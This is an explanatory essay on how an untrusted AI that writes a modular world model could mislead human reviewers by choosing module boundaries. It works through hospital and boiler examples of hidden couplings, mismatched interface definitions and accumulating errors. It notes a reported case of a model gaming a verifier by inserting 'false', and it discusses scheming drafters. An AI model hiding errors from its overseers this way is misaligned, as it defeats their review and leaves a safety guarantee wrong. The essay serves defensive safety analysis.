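# Misleading decomposition: when an untrusted AI chooses the module boundaries of a world model

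## What is a modular world model, and who draws the lines between its modules?

Some plans for safe AI have an AI system write most of a mathematical model of the world, which people then review one part at a time. Because the same AI also decides where the parts begin and end, it could leave an error or an unstated dependence where people reviewing each part separately would not look.

These plans belong to a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) grouped several existing research agendas under that name and gave them a common design with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states formally, in the world model's variables, which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the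 AI system meets the specification according to the model.

A verifier needs a world model to prove that an AI system's outputs won't cause harm in the world. Without one, it can only prove facts about what the system outputs for a given input, such as that a controller never opens a hot-water valve beyond 80 percent. To prove that nobody gets scalded, it needs a description of the pipes, the water and the person in the shower.

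The guarantee therefore holds relative to the model, and if the model is wrong, a system with a flawless proof can still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the specification covers n steps and that there is reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. An AI system with a proof of safety will then stay safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand and about 90 percent if ε is one in ten thousand. The proof does not reduce ε, which depends on how well the model fits the world.

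The same paper responds to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. It argues that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but it covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. Leaving a dependence out of the model is also an assumption, and a reader won't find it stated anywhere in the model.

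### Levels of trust in a model

How much a world model is worth depends on where it came from and who has checked it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model. The assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made.
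- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly generated with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics (roughly, simplifications that leave out nothing that could happen).
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

The worry arises at level 3, where an AI may write the model and safety depends on the human audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which represent uncertainty as well as ordinary logic. They think this could scale because the AI does most of the work, and they place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They name predictive accuracy as the challenge for this method, and at that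 point they don't mention an AI that misleads its auditors.

Safety specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. At level 5, an AI synthesises the parts of a specification and humans audit all of them. That ranks above hand-written specifications for a few limited properties (level 3) and just below hand-written specifications for comprehensive ones (level 6). The wording differs slightly from the world-model scale, where level 3 requires a full audit of the model. A level 5 specification requires an audit of every part, and its one-line definition does not include a check of how the parts fit together. This may well be an accident of phrasing, but auditing every part is different from auditing the whole, as a small example shows.

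### A house, a boiler and a hot-water tank

Take a house in winter where an AI controls the boiler, which heats both the radiators and a hot-water tank. One part of the world model describes how the house gains and loses heat. Another describes how much heat the boiler can produce and where it goes. Each is a *module*, a part that someone can read and review on its own. The house module might be a single equation for the indoor temperature an hour from now:

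T′ = T + 0.1 × (O − T) + 0.5 × H

T is the indoor temperature, O is the outdoor temperature, and H is the heat, in kilowatt-hours, that reaches the radiators during the hour. Every hour, the indoor temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the outdoor temperature, and each kilowatt-hour of heat raises it by half a degree.

Suppose the safety specification requires that a house which starts at 18 °C or more never falls below 18 °C, as long as the outdoor temperature is at least 0 °C. At 18 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors, the house loses 1.8 degrees in an hour, and restoring them takes 3.6 kilowatt-hours of heat. So the house module meets the specification, assuming that H is at least 3.6 whenever the controller calls for heat. The variable H and this assumption form the *interface* between the house module and the boiler module. An interface is the set of variables and assumptions that connect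 a module to the others.

An expert on buildings can check all this without knowing anything about boilers. A heating engineer separately checks the boiler module. If the boiler produces at most 6 kilowatt-hours an hour, she has to check that the tank never takes more than 2.4 of them when the radiators need the other 3.6. A *composition rule* then combines the two results into one about the whole model. Here, the rule is that the specification holds for the combined model if the boiler module guarantees what the house module assumes.

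Someone could also have divided the model into "space heating" and "hot water" modules, each containing a description of the boiler. Every equation might be as accurate as before. But the competition between heating and hot water for the boiler's 6 kilowatt-hours, which used to be inside a module that the heating engineer reads, is now between two modules. It appears in the model only if whoever chose the boundary declared the boiler's capacity as shared. A model's *decomposition* is its division into parts, including the choice of what crosses each interface.

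The *drafter* is the AI that writes the world model and proposes its decomposition, and the *reviewer* is the person or trusted system that checks the modules and interfaces. An *untrusted* drafter is one that nobody assumes to be honest or competent. It need not be malicious. A drafter that failed to notice that there is only one boiler would draw the second set of lines as readily as one that wanted the house to go cold.

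Modularity is still useful, and for large models there may be no alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a world model for self-driving cars that includes the car's other components, the other road users, the layout of the road, the weather, and people's preferences and objectives. Experts would write some of these pieces and machine learning would supply others. No one person is competent to review the whole model, but there are people competent to review each piece. Modules can also be reused and replaced. A model of another house with the same boiler can use the same boiler module, and if the boiler is replaced, the equation for the house doesn't have to change.

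Modularity also makes proofs easier, because a verifier can split one large proof about a system into smaller ones about its components, provided that each component has its own specification. Components of AI systems often don't have one. Dalrymple and colleagues point to techniques from Sanjit Seshia and others that automatically infer a decomposition, together with contracts at the interfaces (statements of what each component assumes and guarantees). So the proposal already includes having a machine choose the module boundaries, as a way to make verification scale.

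### Who does what in ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to build tools for this kind of work is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, is also the first author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI. The original programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed using frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. AI "copilots" at or near human level would help develop the world models under the supervision of domain experts. Teams of humans would then audit the models, because everything the gatekeeper certified would depend on them.

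ARIA set aside £18 million for a machine-learning strand to train the AI side of this partnership. Dalrymple wanted fine-tuned models that could extract equations from scientific papers and clean up inconsistent data. They would also propose ways to turn the data into "a composition of probabilistic models", and discuss the components in threads resembling code review, with humans or possibly with each other. The AI would therefore work on how the components fit together as well as what each one contains. In Dalrymple's own example of linked models, a lockdown, which belongs in a model of an epidemic, changes the demand on the power grid. An epidemiologist and a grid engineer could each approve their own model without either checking that link.

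Participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, raised the open research problem of whether one could construct a safety proof for a composite system from safety proofs for its components. Dalrymple also put the question in an appendix to the thesis.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for software teams, describes the division of labour more concretely. AI assistants would help write world models and specifications through an interface similar to today's AI coding tools, and domain experts would audit, review and edit them. A version-control system would track changes, and proof checkers would check formal arguments.

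In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive by default. He later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. Her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), records the cancellation and moves the £18 million into tooling.

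This probably changes who the drafter will be. Under the 2024 plan, a single UK institution with tight security and a public-interest board would have adapted models specially for the task. Under the present plan, the drafter is likely to be a general-purpose frontier model, or a fleet of agents running on one, that a company trained for other purposes. In Ammann's plan, humans and AI still write the models together. The interface work aims to let a small human team steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents. As machines take over the search for proofs, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so those are what the humans should examine. She wants auditing tools that reveal hidden assumptions, which is the right goal if some of those assumptions lie between modules.

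The programme assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without anyone trusting them blindly, but Ammann writes that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Her team is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. This suggests that proof checking does not remove every need to trust the AI.

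Since May the programme has moved further towards cybersecurity. On its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites rolling applications from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and lists the machine-learning strand as cancelled. ARIA says it will not run a planned second funding round for physical applications, though Ammann's thesis still lists energy grids, epidemics and medical devices as later targets. World models written by AI also remain partly a plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the programme's modelling languages as being for teams of humans "and, later, AI systems".

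The worry about module boundaries is easier to address in software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its May call for cybersecurity proposals, argues that the ways to attack a system purely by sending it data are bounded and can, in principle, be described in full, a claim nobody could make about the influences on an epidemic.

### What a machine can check

The same call contains the best argument for letting an untrusted AI into the process: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A small program called a proof-checking kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, regardless of how it was found. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code, so they need to understand the checker but don't have to read the proof or the system it covers.

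That argument covers only proofs. ARIA itself warns that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real ways to attack a system, and the trusted parts may contain assumptions that fail in use. It is therefore paying for a separate red team, which gets one week in every eight-week cycle to try to break what the other teams have verified.

In the house example, a kernel can confirm that the temperature stays at 18 degrees if the radiators get 3.6 kilowatt-hours, whether a careful engineer or a scheming AI wrote the proof. It cannot confirm that this particular house loses a tenth of the temperature difference every hour. Someone has to measure that with a thermometer, and the readings can refute the model but not prove it. If two modules each describe a boiler, the kernel also cannot establish that the house has only one.

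## Why would choosing the boundaries let an AI mislead its reviewers?

The argument that an untrusted drafter could use its choice of module boundaries to mislead its reviewers has five premises:

1. Reviewers have limited attention, so they cannot examine every way in which the modules might affect each other.
2. They judge each module against its stated interface.
3. The drafter chooses the interfaces.
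4. Some errors are visible only to someone who looks at two or more modules together.
5. A capable drafter can foresee which errors those are.

If all five are true, the drafter can arrange the modules so that a particular error passes review, even though every reviewer is honest, competent and right about their own module.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so the numbered version is reconstructed from works that each support part of it. The closest is *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a contributor to the original position paper on guaranteed safe AI. It warns against fully automating world modelling, because an AI's mistakes or misalignment could then end up in the model. It also mentions scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. It proposes instead that narrow AI systems assist human experts,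 with models that ideally stay "fully human auditable". The essay's warning is about automation in general, and the reconstruction extends it to module boundaries.

### What the premises need

Reviewers' limited attention matters only in large models. With two modules, a careful reviewer will check the only pair, but a hundred modules form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The modules in most of these combinations are unrelated, so reviewers need a shortlist of connections to examine. The obvious shortlist is the set of interfaces that the drafter wrote.

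Plans for AI-written formal work have people review only part of it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a verification "farm" in which AI agents write every theory, proof and line of code, and a person reviews only the specifications. In Ammann's thesis, a small human team audits a much larger fleet of agents, so it would also have to choose what to review.

The premise about stated interfaces is weaker. An engineer who knows generators knows that they can overheat, whether or not temperature appears on the interface. The argument works only if she treats that knowledge as outside her task, perhaps because her instructions cover only the module or because she assumes that somebody else is dealing with the weather. Adding the question "What else could make this fail?" to the review form would be enough to weaken the premise.

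For this to work, people also have to accept the AI's choice of interfaces. If experts sketch the interfaces before the AI fills in the modules, or if a regulator prescribes them, the AI has much less room to mislead reviewers. But some researchers would let an AI do the splitting. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes training a "planner" model, more capable than people, to split hard tasks into subtasks. An AI of roughly human ability would solve and judge each subtask, and the planner would then combine the partial solutions. An earlier proposal left the splitting to humans, but Mai and colleagues think that is hard to scale to complex tasks.

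One example is enough to show that some errors are visible only across interfaces. Mai and colleagues describe an AI that books a restaurant for a group. One subtask asks a person which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that suits everybody, and another books a table. A sensible planner has the AI ask everyone, find the overlap and make one booking. A bad planner could combine the same pieces so that the AI books a table at every restaurant anyone likes and only then looks for the overlap. Each piece would work as well as before. Mai and colleagues call the hypothesis that good parts will lead to a good whole "part-to-complete generalization". They expect it to hold to some extent, but say researchers still have to test it.

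Checking factual claims with language models raises a similar problem. A common method is to split a claim into sub-claims, check each one, and accept the claim if all of them are true. *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a paper on training models for this work, points out that if the split is wrong, even the best possible checking of the sub-claims can give the wrong verdict. For instance, a model might split "the hospital has two independent power supplies" into "the hospital has a mains supply" and "the hospital has a generator". Both are true, but the split drops the word "independent". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered that guarantees a split will preserve a claim's truth.

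The premise about foresight is the most demanding, because the drafter has to know about a real dependence that the reviewers don't have in mind and predict where they will look. The prediction may not be very hard, since a drafter that has seen the review instructions or comments on earlier drafts knows a good deal about what reviewers check. Foresight is also the only premise that the argument doesn't fully need, because errors can end up in the gaps between modules without anyone foreseeing it.

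### A hospital with two power supplies

Suppose a hospital loses power only if the mains supply and the backup generator both fail. The safety specification requires the probability of this to be at most 0.001 in any month. One module describes the mains and another the generator, each with a failure probability of 0.01 a month. Each reviewer checks that number against the records and finds it exactly right.

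The composition rule multiplies the two numbers, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. That is ten times better than the specification requires, so the model passes.

Neither module includes heatwaves, which can cause both failures. A heatwave occurs in any given month with probability 0.02. During a heatwave, air conditioning can overload the grid and the generator can overheat, so each fails with probability 0.4. In other months, each fails with probability about 0.00204. Given whether there is a heatwave, the two failures are independent.

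| Weather | Probability | Mains fails | Generator fails | Weather occurs and both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0032 |
| No heatwave | 0.98 | 0.00204 | 0.00204 | 0.000004 |
| Any month | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.0032 |

Both modules are still exactly right, because 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.00204 = 0.01. But the probability that both supplies fail is about 0.0032, which is 32 times the model's estimate and more than three times the limit. The model predicts a blackout about once in 830 years, but the hospital would have one about every 26 years.

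The generator's reviewer checked how often it fails in an average month. But the hospital relies on the generator in months when the mains fails, and 80 percent of mains failures happen during heatwaves. In months when the mains fails, the generator fails about 32 percent of the time.

In general, the probability that two things both fail is the product of their separate probabilities plus their covariance, a measure of how much they tend to fail together:

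P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

Here the risk is 0.0001 + 0.0031 = 0.0032. The second term, the covariance, makes up nearly all of the risk and isn't a property of either module. A *hidden coupling* is a real dependence between modules that appears on no interface.

The composition rule wrongly assumes that the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication when they discuss fault trees, which are diagrams engineers use to work out how component failures combine into system failures. They state explicitly that the failure rates have to be independent. The method is sound when that condition holds, but somebody has to check it, and reviewers who each read one module don't have the information to do so.

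A composition rule that used the worst case would have caught the problem. If we know only that each supply fails with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail could be anything from 0 to 0.01. The rule would use 0.01, and the model would fail the specification. The drafter would then have to justify a lower number by discussing what the two supplies have in common.

Putting temperature on both interfaces also exposes the problem. Each module then has to give one failure probability for a heatwave and another for other weather, and a weather module supplies the 0.02 probability of a heatwave. The composition rule multiplies the modules' failure probabilities separately for each kind of weather, weights each result by the probability of that weather, and gets 0.0032. The generator's reviewer also gets a better question, which is whether the generator fails with probability 0.4 in extreme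 heat. She could test that by running it in a hot room.

Temperature has to be on both interfaces. If only the mains module includes it, the calculation becomes 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.00204 × 0.01, which is 0.0001 again, and the model passes. A drafter could therefore describe accurately and in detail how heat affects the grid without changing the result.

Some hidden couplings are also too weak to matter. If each supply failed with probability 0.22 in a heatwave, and still 0.01 overall, the hospital would exactly meet its limit. Reviewers need a list of only the shared causes strong enough to change the verdict.

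The coupling between two supplies in a heatwave is easy to find, because reliability engineers know about common causes of failure and look for them. It is harder to find in a large model, where it may run through something that nobody thinks of as a cause of power cuts, such as a software update that both systems install on the same night.

### Four ways to put an error between modules

In the hospital example, the drafter omits a shared cause. An error can also get past the reviewers when both interfaces include the right variable but define it differently. In the earlier house example, H was the heat that reaches the radiators, and the house needed 3.6 kilowatt-hours of it an hour. Suppose the boiler module uses H for the heat that leaves the boiler, and the pipes lose a tenth of it on the way. The boiler module guarantees 3.6 and the house module assumes 3.6, so the interfaces match,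 and an automatic check of units would find nothing wrong because the units match too. But only 3.24 kilowatt-hours reach the radiators, and on a freezing day the house cools from 18 °C to 17.8 °C in the first hour and eventually to 16.2 °C.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a proposal for libraries of software parts that people have vetted, describes this kind of problem in IFTTT, a service that links apps with rules of the form "if this happens, do that". The interfaces between the apps are loosely defined, and studies found that the combinations often behave unpredictably or inefficiently because the meaning of a trigger or action is unclear. The proposal calls for research on interface contracts that a machine can check and a person can read. Such a contract could catch the misunderstanding about H if it recorded where to measure the heat as well as the unit.

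Small errors can also add up. A supply chain model might have ten modules in a row, each overstating by 2 percent how much of its input reaches the next. A reviewer might reasonably accept an error that small in each module, but the ten modules together overstate the final delivery by about 22 percent, since 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, typically leaving about 6 percent. The boundaries determine how many modules there are, and so how many such errors can accumulate. With three larger modules and the same 2 percent tolerance, the total error could reach only about 6 percent even if every module erred in the same direction.

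Finally, the drafter can move the difficulty into a module that nobody can judge. It could keep the mains and generator modules very simple and add a "grid stress" module. This module would be a neural network, trained on years of weather and outage data, whose single output adjusts the risk of a blackout. Experts would easily approve the two simple modules, but everything that matters about heatwaves would be inside the network. A learned component is not suspicious in itself, since *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that world models may contain small neural networks.

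The composition step can serve the same purpose. Mai and colleagues warn that if the planner makes subtasks too simple, it pushes more of the complex logic into the step that combines them. They recommend subtasks that take about human-level intelligence to understand and verify. Their warning implies that smaller modules are not always safer, even though they are easier to read.

If reviewers can't judge a module, they know it and can refuse to approve the model. But after approving nineteen modules out of twenty, they may treat the last one as a formality.

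### Deception, selection and honest mistakes

The hospital loses power just as often whether the drafter hid the heatwave on purpose or never thought of it. But the reason for the omission affects how often such errors occur and what would prevent them.

Deliberate deception has the most preconditions: the drafter has to know about the coupling, want approval more than it wants an accurate model, and choose boundaries with the reviewers in mind. There seems to be no published case of an AI doing this with the modules of a world model.

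Selection can favor misleading boundaries even if the AI doesn't intend to mislead anyone. In an invented example, an AI writes 100 drafts, of which 60 are sound, 20 have an error inside a module and 20 have an error between modules. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors inside modules but only 10% of those between them. They approve 80 drafts, of which 60 are sound, 2 have an error inside a module and 18 have an error between modules. Errors between modules therefore rise from half of all errors before review to 90% afterwards. If the developers then train the AI on the approved drafts, they teach it to draw boundaries like the ones in those drafts, although nobody asked for that and the AI need not have planned it.

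*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on the website of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes the general version of this argument about AI agents that do alignment research. It argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that people could combine correct pieces of research into an overconfident safety assessment. Both points also apply to world models if developers optimise drafters for approval.

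There is some evidence that AI systems learn to exploit a check in this way. Philipp cites a pipeline in which a model learned to get programs through a verifier by inserting the assumption "false", from which any statement follows. That crude trick is easy to search for, but an omitted variable is harder to find because it leaves no suspicious line.

The training method that Mai and colleagues sketch shows how the pressure could arise in a system that splits tasks. The planner's reward is a score for the correctness of the complete solution plus the sum of the subtask scores. The scores for alignment with human values come only from the subtasks, so the planner gets no direct feedback on whether it has combined them in an acceptable way. Mai and colleagues say that part-to-complete generalization has to fill this gap. They also argue that decomposition makes loopholes harder to exploit,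 because an exploit in the composition would have to pass every component's check at once. The hospital example is a reason to doubt this, because both modules are true and the drafter can therefore satisfy their checks without difficulty.

Honest mistakes are probably the most common cause at present. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to translate informal mathematics into a formal language. The documents it prepares for human review very often mix simple mistakes, such as a wrong convention, with serious ones, such as a hidden assumption that isn't in the informal text. AI auditors fix the simple mistakes and pass the harder ones to people with an analysis. This suggests that AI can help find unstated assumptions as well as introduce them, at least where there is an original text to compare with. A world model describes the world directly, so it has no such text.

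If the drafter is merely careless, asking it, or another AI, what the mains and the generator have in common may be enough. That could also work with a drafter shaped by selection, though the benefit might fade if developers then trained it on how much reviewers liked its answers. If the drafter is deceptive, reviewers can't rely much on its answer, and somebody else has to look for the shared causes.

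Reviewers will rarely know which kind of drafter they have. Philipp sensibly requires the design to hold even if an agent behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing, though he doesn't assume that his agents are malicious in a targeted way. As one defence, he freezes each specification after review so that the agents implementing it can't weaken it. He acknowledges that people can still freeze a wrong specification. They could freeze a badly chosen set of interfaces in the same way.

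Philipp also tested the farm by planting defects in it. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process around them had six gaps, which he then fixed. The gaps show that strong individual checks can still be connected in a way that lets defects through, although none of these gaps was a hidden coupling.

### Don't human modellers do the same?

People also draw boundaries that hide problems, usually without meaning to. In 2022, alignment researchers had a closely related dispute over "problem factorization", the idea of solving a problem too big for one person by splitting it into small pieces for many people or many copies of an AI.

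The critics argued that people are bad at splitting problems in general. Production lines show that some problems split well, but somebody had to find those splits, and good new ones are scarce. Things get lost between departments in a large organisation even though most people there mean well. One engineer who shared this view recalled that ten people designing a product had to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding of the task heavily overlapped. The project would have failed with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time.

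The critics also pointed to an experiment by Ought, a research organisation, in which people each worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes and left notes for the next person. According to one participant, the notes were mostly useless and progress rarely accumulated. Eventually somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone.

Defenders of factorization replied that AI systems differ from office workers. Copies of one model could share a goal and avoid office politics. They could all use an elaborate method of cooperating that had been worked out once, and they could devote nearly all of their effort to checking. Some defenders also thought the critics were too pessimistic about people, since companies keep hiring and groups regularly achieve things that individuals can't.

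The critics' best answer was that feedback from watching a scheme at work won't reveal what it misses if nobody knows where its gaps are. Adding checkers doesn't help unless somebody can tell whether they are asking the right questions. The same applies to module-by-module review, where the hospital's reviewers could repeat their work a hundred times and confirm 0.01 every time.

The dispute was mostly about whether factorization can solve hard problems, and much less about deception. It supports the claim that honest people lose things at boundaries, which makes it more plausible that an AI's choice of boundaries could mislead reviewers by mistake. It doesn't show that an AI drafter would do worse than a human team.

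Choosing the boundaries might let an AI mislead its reviewers. In a human team, the grid engineer and the generator engineer usually have to agree on the interface between their modules, and one of them may mention last summer's heatwave while they discuss it. If a single AI writes both modules, that discussion need not happen. Developers can also put an AI through far more rounds of review than any human modeller would face, which gives selection more time to have an effect.

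A single AI can keep much more of a large model in view than any person can, so an honest and capable drafter might well find more shared causes than a human team would. Its performance relative to people therefore depends largely on its honesty, which reviewers can't assume when the drafter is untrusted. Matching human modellers also wouldn't be enough for a plan that offers a quantitative guarantee, because a hidden coupling makes the guarantee wrong no matter who overlooked it.

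### Why wouldn't a deceptive AI just lie inside a module?

An AI could also mislead reviewers by stating a false number, and if the review is poor, that would be easier than choosing misleading boundaries. For example, it could write that the generator fails with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01. But this is a specific false claim that an expert is reviewing, and she can compare it with ten years of monthly tests. Over that time, a generator with a true failure probability of 0.01 would fail about once, while one with a probability of 0.001 would most likely not fail at all. The record of a single generator is weak evidence, but she can also look at records for others of the same type.

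The drafter can omit temperature from the interfaces without falsifying any number, so every figure the experts check agrees with the records. If somebody later discovers the coupling, the omission looks like an ordinary oversight that human modellers also make. The drafter therefore risks less than it would by giving a false failure rate, which would be harder to explain.

The better the experts are at checking individual modules, the more a deceptive drafter gains by putting the error between modules instead of inside one. A better generator expert won't catch that error as long as her job is only to confirm the 0.01.

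Reviewers can make the omission riskier for the drafter by requiring an explicit statement about dependence. For example, the drafter might have to state on the interface that nothing except the listed variables substantially raises the chance that the mains and the generator fail in the same month. Leaving out temperature would make that statement false, and an expert may find a counterexample in a single hot week of the outage records.

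## Does a machine-checked proof make the choice of boundaries harmless?

An explicit statement on an interface helps only if it is true, and a machine can partly check whether it is. The best reply to the worry about module boundaries relies on such checking. Suppose the composition rule is sound (it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion) and a trusted program applies it. A badly chosen boundary can then make a proof impossible or too slow to find, but it can't lead to a proof of something false.

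The reply is right about the mathematics. Its conclusion concerns the model, though, and the drafter also decides what the model contains.

### The assume-guarantee rule

The standard composition rule comes from assume-guarantee reasoning, which Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, trace to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. The rule works with *contracts*, the statements of what each module assumes and guarantees. Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, give the simplest form of the rule, for two modules M1 and M2 and a property P:

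1. M1 guarantees P if its surroundings satisfy an assumption A.
2. M2 satisfies A, whatever its surroundings do.
3. Therefore, M1 and M2 together guarantee P.

In the house example, M1 is the house and P is the requirement that it stays at 18 °C or more. M2 is the boiler, and A is the assumption that the radiators get at least 3.6 kilowatt-hours an hour. For simplicity, suppose that the heating is always on and that it is never below 0 °C outdoors.

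Capucci and Myers reduce the first premise to a check of a single step. If the current state is safe and the inputs satisfy the assumption, the next state must be safe too. For the house, this takes one line:

T′ = 0.9 × T + 0.1 × O + 0.5 × H ≥ 16.2 + 0 + 1.8 = 18

If the house is warm enough now, it will be warm enough in an hour, and therefore in every later hour.

Suppose the boiler can send only 3 kilowatt-hours to the radiators, and a dishonest drafter wants to hide this. If the drafter leaves the assumption at 3.6, the second premise fails, because the boiler module guarantees only 3. If it lowers the assumption to 3, the first premise fails, because a house at 18 °C would cool to 17.7 °C on a freezing day. No other number satisfies both premises, so there is no proof.

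It doesn't matter who proposes the assumption, because the checker tests both premises. Bobaru and colleagues use a program to find the assumption. In their example, one module takes in a message, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. A second module receives the message, outputs it and acknowledges it. The property to check is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input.

The program starts with the loosest possible assumption, that the second module may do anything at any time. The check fails because, under this assumption, the module might output a message before receiving any. The program then confirms that the actual module can't do this and tightens the assumption just enough to rule it out. The second check succeeds. An untrusted AI could propose assumptions in the same way, and its bad guesses would only waste time.

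Larger models also need a proof about the connections between modules. Capucci and Myers's rule requires the modules' guarantees, together with the assumptions of the whole system, to imply what each module assumes. The modules' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole. HAMR, a set of tools for building embedded software, similarly checks that the sender's guarantee implies the receiver's assumption for every connection. A machine can therefore do some of the checks that people miss when they review each module alone, at least for the connections that somebody declared.

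Capucci and Myers also have a version of the rule for systems that settle back to a stable state after a disturbance. Connecting modules can reduce the margin by which disturbances die away. The rule adds up these reductions, and the proof of stability works only if some margin is left. This accounting would help with small errors that accumulate across many modules. ARIA funded both authors, but their paper develops the abstract algebra and leaves practical tools to later work.

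### When two modules rely on each other

The rule above covers dependence in only one direction, because M2 must satisfy A without any help from M1. Real modules often rely on each other, and careless circular reasoning can then prove a false claim.

Take two power stations that each need electricity from the other to run. "Station 1 runs if station 2 runs" is true, and so is "station 2 runs if station 1 runs". These statements don't prove that both stations run, because they are also true when both are off.

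*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes a related flaw in the obvious way to write a contract: "if the surroundings always meet the assumption, the module always meets the guarantee". A module can break its guarantee first and still satisfy this contract if its surroundings break the assumption later. Station 1 could shut down at noon and still comply, because station 2 would lose its supply and shut down soon afterwards.

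Their solution requires the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption. Each station then has to be running at the start and keep running for at least one step, say a second, after the other stops. Neither can be the first to stop, and they can't stop at the same moment, so both keep running.

*Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, a Caltech thesis, examined symmetric combinations of modules and contracts and found that only one of them avoids circular dependence. In that combination, modules don't react to an input until the next step, and contracts have a similar delay.

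A drafter could exploit an unsound rule, so people have to check the rule itself. But they only have to do this once, because the same rule can serve every model.

When two contracts are combined, their definitions have to match. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) combines two contracts about what an AI agent may do. The agent may do only what both allow and nothing that either forbids, and it gets the smaller of the two budgets. But the combined contract takes its definitions of resources, costs and data flows from the first contract alone. The theorem that an agent obeying the combined contract obeys both originals therefore holds only if the definitions are identical. If one contract measured cost in dollars and the other in hours, for example, their budgets could not be meaningfully compared.

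*ECM Contracts* (2026), a proposal for robot software modules, has checks closer to what the house with one boiler needs. When two modules run together, their units and coordinate frames must match, and their combined demands must not exceed the machine's capacity. A similar capacity rule would catch the competition for the boiler's heat, but only if the drafter had declared the boiler as shared.

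### How much the choice of split matters

Checking a whole system at once often takes too much computation because the modules' state counts multiply. Ten modules with ten states each have up to ten billion combined states. Splitting the system is meant to avoid this, and whether a proof is feasible can depend on the split.

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested how much splitting helps. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, using two verification programs and assumptions generated by software. They then made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks, and compared the results with checking each system whole.

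Splitting let the researchers verify larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. They called the results discouraging. A poor choice of split can't explain the results, because they tried every two-way split.

A program can also choose how to divide the system. Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, proposed a fully automatic method that divides the system and finds the assumptions. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, found that the success of assume-guarantee reasoning "depends critically on the construction of suitable abstraction modules", which are simplified versions of parts of the system.

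These findings fit the reply that a bad split leads to a slow or failed proof. But that also gives the drafter some power. If only a few splits lead to a proof in reasonable time, and the drafter finds them, reviewers who dislike its boundaries may have no other proof to use. These studies are old, and AI systems that are good at finding proofs may now make many more splits workable.

### Boundaries that software can enforce

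The most impressive practical example is HACMS, a programme in which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, use cars to explain the problem. A car contains dozens of small computers on several internal networks. In 2010, researchers showed that these networks were all connected, so every computer could send messages to every other. The next year they broke in through a specially encoded song on a CD, and could replace the software throughout the car. A review of the brakes alone would probably have missed this route.

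At the start of HACMS, a red team took control of a small quadcopter in flight. The programme's engineers then rebuilt its software, using assume-guarantee contracts to verify properties of the whole system. In the second phase, they divided one of the quadcopter's two computers into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including all communication with the ground, and the other ran an unverified camera application on Linux.

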